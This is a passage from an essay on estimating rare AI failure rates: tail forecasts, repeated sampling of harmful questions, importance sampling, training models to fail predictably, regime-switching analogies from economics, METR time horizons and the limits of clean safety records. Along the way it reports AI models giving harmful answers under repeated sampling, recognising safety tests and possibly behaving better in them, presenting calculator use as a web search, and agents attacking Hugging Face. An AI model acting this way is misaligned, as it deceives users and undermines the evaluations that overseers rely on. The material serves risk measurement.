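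All these forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and a popular service handles billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking it would be prohibitively expensive. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source and assumed that attackers don't adapt. Both choices make forecasting easier than it would be in practice.

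### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often models give harmful answers to questions they normally refuse. They put 313 harmful questions to five open-weight models, without using tricks to get around the models' safety training. First they took each model's most likely reply to each question, as many safety tests do. Then they sampled 10,000 replies to each question.

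| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, single reply | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking also depended on the number of replies. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B did, but to more after 1,000 replies per question. A buyer who used a short test to choose between them could have picked the one that was worse under repeated questioning.

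These percentages count questions that got at least one harmful answer, so they aren't failure rates per reply. A question with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each reply has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 10,000 replies, so it would probably count towards the right-hand column. The same arithmetic applies to mistakes by the language model that judged the replies. If it wrongly labelled one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag about 63% of the questions even for a perfectly safe model. But it flagged only 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, which implies that it wrongly flagged no more than about 1 in 50,000 of that model's harmless replies. If the judge was about as reliable on the other models, its mistakes can't explain most of the 74%.

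Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. Testing one wording thousands of times can therefore reveal no failures even when a similar wording fails about one time in five.

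### Making failures common in order to count them

Sampling 10,000 replies to every question takes a lot of computation, and 10,000 is still too few to measure rarer failures. Importance sampling is a standard way to reduce the number of samples needed. Evaluators draw samples from an altered process in which failures are more common, then give each failure less weight to correct for the change. If a particular failure is 1,000 times as likely under the altered process as under the real one, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The weighted average is then an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate.

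Angell and colleagues sampled replies from an altered version of each model that was more willing to give harmful answers. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples for about the same accuracy, and let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

The method works well only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. If the original can fail in a way that the altered model almost never does, the estimate will usually leave that failure out. Building the altered model also required access to the original's internal parameters, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have.

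Evaluators can apply the same idea to inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that finds the kinds of question a model often gets wrong, concentrates the tests there and corrects for the imbalance. It can estimate error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% to within about 1% of their value. For a model that fails about once in 4,000 questions, ordinary testing would need about 39 million questions to reach that precision. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4, a difference that a typical benchmark would not detect.

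A third approach needs only a model's replies. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with randomly generated prompts, keep those that produced the most extreme replies, explore variations on them and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. They used this method to estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive replies from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 prompts.

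The estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated. Eshra and colleagues say the estimates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but don't show how often real users would see the behaviour. A failure rate depends on the mix of inputs tested, so two accurate tests can disagree because they used different mixes.

### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the Gumbel-tail method on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. For 11 models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, they measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes.

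With 44 test prompts, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. A typical error would be smaller, because these figures are for the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst, and 44 is fewer than half the prompts in Jones and colleagues' smallest test set. The figures also cover only one kind of behaviour. But the problem didn't go away in larger models. Among the Gemma 3 models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

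Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to two assumptions. The first is that the tail stays straight out to the size of the deployment. If it curves upwards, the highest scores rise faster than the line and the forecast is too low. If the scores have a ceiling, the line can overshoot it.

The second assumption is that the test set includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If one of these kinds is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use, the line won't account for the failures it causes. The concentrated model is an extreme example. Its ordinary inputs all have an elicitation probability of zero, so no formula could predict the bad inputs from a test that contains only ordinary ones.

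Chance variation in the ten highest scores is a separate source of error, and it tends to make the forecast too high. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. The tendency makes the method look cautious, but it offers no protection when the test has missed a whole category of input.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Since the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the formula. In their method, forecastability training, they repeatedly split a large set of training inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest risks in the deployment from the test set, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

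A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks adjustments that would raise the risk on the inputs it uses.

The main experiment used a small language model instructed to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Forecastability training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, and the error itself by a factor of nearly eight. Ordinary safety training, which lowers the risk without taking the forecast into account, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six,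 as did correcting only the forecast.

The more accurate forecasts make little practical difference, because both kinds of training also cut the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude. A model that still has some risk is a better test of the idea, and for that case Schwarzer and Niekum used a gentler version of the training, designed to change the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 4.4 in the password task and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, which roughly halves the error itself.

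They also trained a simulated agent to cross a grid with rare traps. Forecastability training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to do the task better. When they added a correction to each forecast, the error fell by a factor of 52 with forecastability training and 26 with ordinary training.

In their first runs on real prompts, the forecasts improved, but the models they checked could no longer give usable replies to ordinary questions and produced mostly asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence for the method. The gentler version avoided this collapse. They also checked whether the password-trained models had learned to reveal the password later in a reply, past the part the training covered. In 8,064 sampled replies, the original model revealed it 388 times and the trained one never did.

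The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. The training also needs examples of the rare inputs or similar ones. It can make known kinds of failure easier to forecast, but there is no evidence that it helps with kinds nobody has thought of.

### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

All these methods assume that a model responds to a test input as it would to the same request in ordinary use. To see how easily a model could tell the difference, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, and 5.4% of those from real use.

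In two groups of tests for scheming and cheating, the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a safety test in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, against 0.018% in real use. An automated monitor also judged more often in the tests that such reasoning had affected the model's decisions. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one, but if it does behave better, its measured elicitation probabilities will be too low, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

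Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make tests more like real use. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 classified these replays as tests about as often as it did real conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release.

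The largest error in the forecasts for GPT-5.4 concerned the model using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the live product, which they think they can fix. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

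Replaying conversations is also a poor way to find very rare failures. According to OpenAI, the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur about 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, which is importance sampling again. They warn that even this could miss failures caused by a new model's added abilities, because conversations with an older model may never have required those abilities.

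## What happens to a forecast when the system behind the data changes?

A new AI model with abilities that its predecessor lacked can fail in new ways, so the predecessor's record may no longer be a good guide to how the new model will fail. Economists face the same problem when an expansion turns into a recession or a government abandons a fixed exchange rate. They usually model the change itself as an event with some probability.

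### Hidden states

James Hamilton's 1989 model assumes that the economy is in one of two states, expansion or recession, which nobody can observe directly. Growth follows a bell curve whose mean depends on the state. Each quarter, the economy stays in its current state or moves to the other, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state.

Hamilton fitted the model to American output from the early 1950s to 1984. He estimated that output grew about 1.2% a quarter in expansions and shrank about 0.4% a quarter in recessions. An expansion had about a 90% chance of continuing into the next quarter, and a recession about 75%. An expansion would therefore last about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 quarters on average, and a recession about four.

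Because the states are hidden, an analyst keeps a running probability that the economy is in recession and updates it every quarter. Suppose that probability was 10% last quarter, and that each quarter an expansion has a 5% chance of ending and a recession has a 75% chance of continuing. Before any new figure arrives, the probability of recession this quarter is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 12%.

Then the statistics office reports that output fell at an annual rate of 3%. If annualised growth averages 4.5% in expansions and −1% in recessions, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points in both, that figure is about 8.4 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a recession rise by the same factor, which raises its probability from 12% to about 53%. A second quarter of −3% raises it to 86%, because two such quarters are hard to explain as bad luck.

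The same method works for markets. Some of the regimes in Ang and Timmermann's survey match known policy changes. For example, American interest rates behaved very differently between 1979 and 1982, when the Federal Reserve was targeting the money supply.

A simple calculation supports the finding that switching produces fat tails. Suppose daily returns follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1% on calm days and 3% on turbulent days, and one day in ten is turbulent. A fall of more than 5% then happens about once in 209 trading days. A single bell curve with the same overall variance would produce one about every 41 years.

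### Twenty calm years

Suppose a country has 10,000 banks. Each bank has a 0.01% chance of failing in a year during a calm regime and a 5% chance during a dangerous one. Each year, a calm regime has a 2% chance of ending, and a dangerous regime has a 20% chance.

Over a long period, the country spends 0.02/(0.02 + 0.20) = 9.1% of its years in the dangerous regime, so the long-run failure rate is 0.091 × 5% + 0.909 × 0.01%, or about 0.46% a year. But a country that starts calm has a 0.98^20 = 67% chance of staying calm for 20 years. An analyst would then see about 20 failures in 200,000 bank-years and estimate a rate of 0.01%, about 1/46 of the long-run rate.

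The usual error bars don't help, because they account for chance variation within the calm regime but not for the possibility of another regime. With 20 failures, the 95% range is about 0.006% to 0.015%, and even the top of that range is 30 times too low.

Someone who knew all the parameters would not forecast 0.46% for next year either, because the country is currently calm:

| Years ahead | Chance of being in the dangerous regime | Forecast failure rate |
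|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.43% |
| Long run | 9.1% | 0.46% |

The rate estimated from the calm record is therefore 11 times too low for next year and 43 times too low for ten years ahead. A recent record predicts the near future better than the distant future, and how quickly its accuracy falls depends on the switching probabilities.

An analyst with data from only the 20 calm years could not have made this table. The probability of that record depends only on the calm failure rate and the chance of staying calm. The 5% and the 20% do not affect it, so a dangerous regime in which every bank fails fits the data as well as one in which almost none do. The record does limit the plausible chance of leaving the calm regime. If that chance were above 14% a year, the probability of 20 calm years in a row would be less than 5%. Any lower chance, including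 zero, is compatible with the data.

More data of the same kind would tighten the estimate of the calm rate and leave the dangerous rate exactly as unknown as before.

With 10,000 banks, the analyst would at least notice the switch once it came, because failures would jump from about one a year to about 500. With a single bank, quiet years are nearly uninformative, since a bank in the dangerous regime also survives 95% of years. Starting from the long-run 9.1%, no number of quiet years brings the probability of being in the dangerous regime below about 7.5%, because the regime can change while this weak evidence accumulates.

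### The peso problem

Forecasters can learn about a regime that is missing from their data by looking at what people will pay to avoid it. Mexico held its peso at 8 US cents from 1954 to 1976. In the early 1970s, Mexican bank deposits still paid more interest than American ones, and an economist studying those years might have concluded that investors were ignoring free money. In 1976 the government let the peso float, and it fell to about 5 cents. The extra interest had probably compensated depositors for the risk of such a fall. Economists call it a peso problem when prices reflect an event that does not appear in the sample.

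Suppose the extra interest was 3% a year and everyone expected any devaluation to cost 37.5%, the size of a fall from 8 cents to 5. The extra interest then offsets the expected loss if the chance of devaluation is 0.03/0.375 = 8% a year. At that rate there is a 43% chance of going ten years without one, so a decade of collecting the extra interest with no devaluation would not show that investors were irrational.

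The price gives only the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so a 4% chance of losing 75% would justify the same 3%. Investors may also demand extra compensation for bearing the risk. The explanation is also too flexible, since an economist can attribute almost any unexplained profit to a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

Market prices probably carry less information about AI catastrophe than about devaluations, because an investor who correctly predicted the fall of the peso could collect the winnings, but nobody can collect on a bet that pays out after human extinction. Records from other countries can also show what happens in a regime that a country has not yet experienced, although markets that closed permanently tend to be missing from them. We have no comparable records for advanced AI, because we know of no other planet where it has been developed.

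### Time horizons

We can observe how fast AI systems are changing. METR measures this with the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent often finishes much sooner than the human would.

METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At that rate the horizon grows about 10-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend.

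In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from there would have given a forecast of about 7 hours for November 2026, and 27 hours only in December 2027. The tasks changed in between, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast was far off.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the human completion times used to measure AI time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction for one plausible kind of error. One untested possibility is that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

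Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a human 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart need not mean steady progress, and fast growth between 2 and 30 minutes could be an artefact of how little the difficulty changes over that range. The latest time horizons are far above it, which makes their fast growth harder to dismiss.

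The pace matters when using a safety record because the record mixes old and new systems. At a 3.6-month doubling time, incidents from the past 12 months come from models whose horizons differ by up to a factor of ten.

### A change of regime or a steeper trend?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability, using data up to early 2026. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added a data point and repeated. This tested how well each curve predicted later data rather than how well it fitted the past.

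Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which write out extended working before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI points out that the other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and training by trial and error works best.

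AI developers' switch to reasoning models looks like a change of regime, but Hamilton's model can't estimate it. Recessions recur, so past ones are informative about the next, whereas developers have made this switch only once and are not going to switch back.

Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well in Epoch AI's test, but they have very different implications. If the doubling time has settled at 3.6 months, horizons would grow about 10-fold in one year and 100-fold in two. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, they would grow about 14-fold in the first year, which is hard to distinguish from 10-fold given the measurement error. Over two years, however, they would grow about 1,400-fold, and the formula reaches infinity after three.

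No real quantity can grow without limit, so a different regime must eventually take over. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because there is no sign yet of a slowdown and small changes in the data would change the fitted ceiling a lot. The slowdown is impossible to estimate before it begins, as the dangerous regime was for the banks.

Knowing why AI progress accelerated would help a forecaster more than knowing the shape of the curve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR thinks most of the increase is probably due to AI doing AI research. If so, better models speed up the work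 that produces better models, which is a reason to expect further acceleration.

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist (2024) offers a more mundane explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued into 2026. OpenAI's progress on Epoch's overall index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company has had one doubling, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's came from the same improvement in training, arriving later. If so, the acceleration could be a one-off.

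Outsiders can't easily settle this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway.

### A break that only one measure shows

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November 2026. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR gets 4 to 10 times as fast,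 depending on how it fits the trend.

Oddly, general capability indexes show no break in early 2026 but do show one in 2024, when loss shows none. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, from almost three years earlier, but had barely better loss.

Part of the explanation is that loss leaves out everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). METR suggests, as Techkoll reports, that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, which could raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly moves. An analyst would have needed benchmarks to see the 2024 change and loss to see the 2026 one.

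Even the break in the loss may not be a new regime. In another LessWrong thread, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the kink is two years of delayed research arriving at once. If so, the old slope understates the underlying trend and the new one overstates it. From late 2022 to November 2026, the two lines together imply that the loss fell by about 0.19, or 0.047 a year, which is twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one.

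Anthropic's curve gives gw some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, in part because its earlier progress never stalled. A few more models should help show whether the faster progress comes from a backlog, which would run out, or from a new regime, which wouldn't. Until then, it would be reckless either to extend the 0.156 slope for several years or to dismiss it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's next internal model is better still.

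### How the forecasters did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd's own forecasts are a good example of the error. In March 2025 he correctly argued that the main sources of progress would keep working, then extrapolated the trend to the end of 2026. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, this gave a score of 32%. Models reached 94% by September.

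Aggressive forecasts can also be wrong. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which progress keeps accelerating, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 75%, what the scenario expected in 12 months takes 16.

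There is also less evidence here than one might expect from the number of forecasters, because they were all predicting the same 18 months. If AI progress happened to be unusually fast in that period, nearly everyone would have been wrong together. Still, the result shows that a good forecasting record may not transfer to a new subject. The superforecasters earned theirs on questions about elections and wars, which are different processes from AI development.

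The worry about AI progress is that harm may change abruptly at some threshold along the trend. Faster progress doesn't by itself mean that AI has become more dangerous, because a steady trend with a steeper slope only brings the same abilities sooner.

### Do thresholds create fat tails?

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect thresholds to the size of losses. The model has a randomly varying parameter z, which could be the computing power used in training, how autonomously a system acts, or the strength of attacks on it. When z is below a threshold c, the loss Y is zero. Above c, the system jumps to a new state and the loss depends on z. Perrier claims that near the threshold the probability of a huge loss matches the probability of crossing, and that the losses follow a fat-tailed distribution.

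This holds if the loss is greatest just past the threshold and falls with distance, as in

Y = 1/(z − c)^k, for z above c

The loss then exceeds a large amount y only if z lands in the narrow strip between c and c + y^(−1/k). The probability of landing there is roughly the width of the strip times f(c), the probability density of z at the threshold:

P(Y > y) ≈ f(c) × y^(−1/k)

The loss has a power-law tail with exponent 1/k, whatever the distribution of z, provided z has some chance of falling close to c. Its mean is infinite if k is 1 or more. A thin-tailed parameter can therefore produce a fat-tailed loss. For example, suppose z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, c is 2 and k is 1. The chance of crossing the threshold is 2.3%. The chance of a loss above 10 is 0.49%, above 100 it is 0.053%, and above 1,000 it is 0.0054%.

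Now suppose that the loss grows with distance past the threshold:

Y = (z − c)^k, for z above c

The loss exceeds y only if z exceeds c + y^(1/k), so the tail of the loss comes from the tail of z, and the threshold doesn't add a fat tail of its own. With the same bell curve and k = 1, the chance of a loss above 1 is 0.13%, above 2 it is 0.003%, and above 4 it is about one in a billion. If z follows a power law with exponent a, the loss follows one with exponent a/k. If z has a maximum, so does the loss.

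Perrier's proof mixes these two cases, which no single loss function can satisfy. It assumes that the loss becomes infinite as z approaches the threshold from above, so the offset past the threshold that corresponds to a loss of y shrinks to zero as y grows. It then substitutes a loss that grows with distance, for which the offset increases without limit. The inequality is also reversed for the case where the theorem could work, since the largest losses there come from z just below the offset point, not above it. Taken literally, the formula implies that a trillion-dollar loss is about as likely as crossing the threshold at all.

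The weaker claim that a huge loss is never more likely than a crossing still holds, because no loss happens without a crossing. Keeping the parameter away from the threshold is therefore good advice in both cases. Following it requires knowing which parameter matters and where the threshold is, and nobody has located a threshold by crossing it.

We can only guess which case AI resembles. For most harms, it seems natural that a system further past a threshold does more damage. But danger could peak just past the threshold if subtle failures spread unnoticed while obvious ones lead people to shut the system down at once.

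### Does non-ergodicity make general AI impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, draw the opposite lesson from changing systems. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that matches human intelligence in every respect, is impossible, so fears of machines taking over are misplaced.

Their argument starts with machine learning, which adjusts a model to make few errors on a sample of data. A low error rate on that sample guarantees a low error rate in use only if both sets of data come from the same distribution. They argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, complex systems that keep producing situations unlike any in the past. They conclude that training data can never be an adequate sample, and that a machine can't acquire people's ability to respond sensibly to the unprecedented.

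They reject the reply that a large enough network can represent any function, because this doesn't show that training will find the right function, or that a stable one exists. They also reject the reply that a computer could simulate a brain, because nobody could measure the roughly 10^26 particles involved.

Most of this is correct about guarantees, but many methods work well without them, presumably including human learning. People also learn from a limited past, and Landgrebe and Smith agree that brains are physical and cope with novelty. A machine doesn't have to simulate a brain to do what a brain does.

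The argument also relies on non-ergodicity where it should rely on regime change. In the banking example, the economy always returns to calm, so its long-run failure rate is well defined, yet 20 calm years are poor evidence about the next crisis. In Peters's coin toss, wealth is non-ergodic, but a player can learn the odds from a few thousand tosses. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the coin toss is too simple to generalise to complex systems. Their conclusion therefore depends on the claim that such systems have no learnable regularities of the right kind, which is the point in dispute.

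Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about benchmarks are better founded. They describe an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and some models could reproduce reference solutions from memory. Memorised answers make models look better than they are, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse. Landgrebe and Smith admit that a flawed benchmark doesn't prove that models lack the ability it was meant to test.

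They make one prediction we can check, which is that tests built from unseen material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of text absent from their training. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. No training text contained it, because nobody had written it, so the prediction is wrong, at least in this general form.

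A defender could fairly reply that mathematics has fixed rules, while the argument concerns open-ended settings such as conversation and practical life. Most of the best evidence does come from well-defined settings. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR found that agents did much worse when it judged their work as a whole. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not following a fixed set of rules, and nobody had prepared them to organise an attack on a message board.

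Even if machines can never match people at everything, they could still do enormous damage. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the conditions in which a system is used always differ from those in which it was trained. If so, they also differ from those in which it was tested, and a clean safety record would be as poor a guide to future behaviour as a high benchmark score.

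## Does a record without catastrophe show that the risk is small?

A record without catastrophe is poor evidence about a system that has since changed. If the system has stayed the same, the record puts an upper limit on its failure rate, but that limit is often higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

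(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula to surgeons, because a surgeon who has had no complications so far may still have a complication rate above zero.

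A model that passes all 1,000 of its tests could still fail in 0.3% of uses, or 3,000 times in a million. Lowering that upper limit to one failure in a million uses takes three million tests without a failure.

The upper limit is the highest failure rate that the tests don't rule out, but it is a bad estimate of the actual rate. If model A failed once in 500 tests and model B never failed in 1,000, a buyer who compares A's observed rate of 0.2% with B's upper limit of 0.3% will choose A, which did worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and adds that the pessimism builds up when people combine limits. Ten components that each passed 1,000 tests have individual limits of 0.3%, which add up to 3%. But if their failure rates added up to 3%, the chance that all ten would pass every test would be about 1 in 10 trillion. The correct limit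 for their combined failure rate is still 0.3%.

A proper estimate needs a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends basing it on real knowledge, because different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 1,000 clean tests, two standard priors meant to represent ignorance give expected failure rates of about 1,000 and 500 per million.

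### Demonstrating very low failure rates

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

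Google's fleet of 55 self-driving cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles without a death, but average human drivers would have had a 98.6% chance of doing the same.

Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is much harder to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is

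t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To have a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

An observer with good reasons for confidence can claim more than the record alone supports, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to claim even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, after testing it for only 1,000. To make that claim, the observer must essentially have believed it before the test started.

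One possible reason to trust a new software product is that the developer's methods have always worked before. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh product falls short. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

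Testing finds the frequent faults first, and those that remain can be extremely rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing a fault can introduce a worse one, so evidence about the repaired program has to come largely from after the repair. Retraining an AI model can change far more of its behaviour than a repair to one part of a program.

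Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now about the test itself. If a system has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and the test set-up has a 1% chance of being unable to detect failures, the probability that the system is unsafe never falls below about 1%, however many tests it passes.

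### Five quiet years

The Bayesian method also applies to years without a catastrophe. Such a year has a probability of 99% if the annual risk is 1% and 90% if it is 10%, so each one multiplies the odds of the lower risk by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. Five such years multiply the odds by 1.1^5, or about 1.6. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should then put 62% on the lower one.

| Quiet years | Factor favouring 1% a year over 10% | Factor favouring 0.1% a year over 1% |
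|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.6 |
| 100 | about 14,000 | 2.5 |

A century without catastrophe is enough to rule out an annual risk of 10%, but it barely distinguishes a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. Over the following century, the probability of catastrophe would be 63% at an annual risk of 1% and 10% at an annual risk of 0.1%.

These factors assume that the hazard rate stayed the same throughout. Suppose one theory of AI says the hazard rate is always 0.1% a year, while another says it is 0.1% until AI agents can complete month-long projects on their own, and 10% from then on. Years without a catastrophe before that threshold don't favour either theory, just as the calm years in the banking example were no guide to the dangerous regime. The best public models are still short of the threshold, at about 27 hours on METR's measure.

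If the threshold were one hour instead, public models would have crossed it around March 2025. The record since then covers less than two years and would favour the safer theory by a factor of only about 1.2.

### What repeated safe use does show

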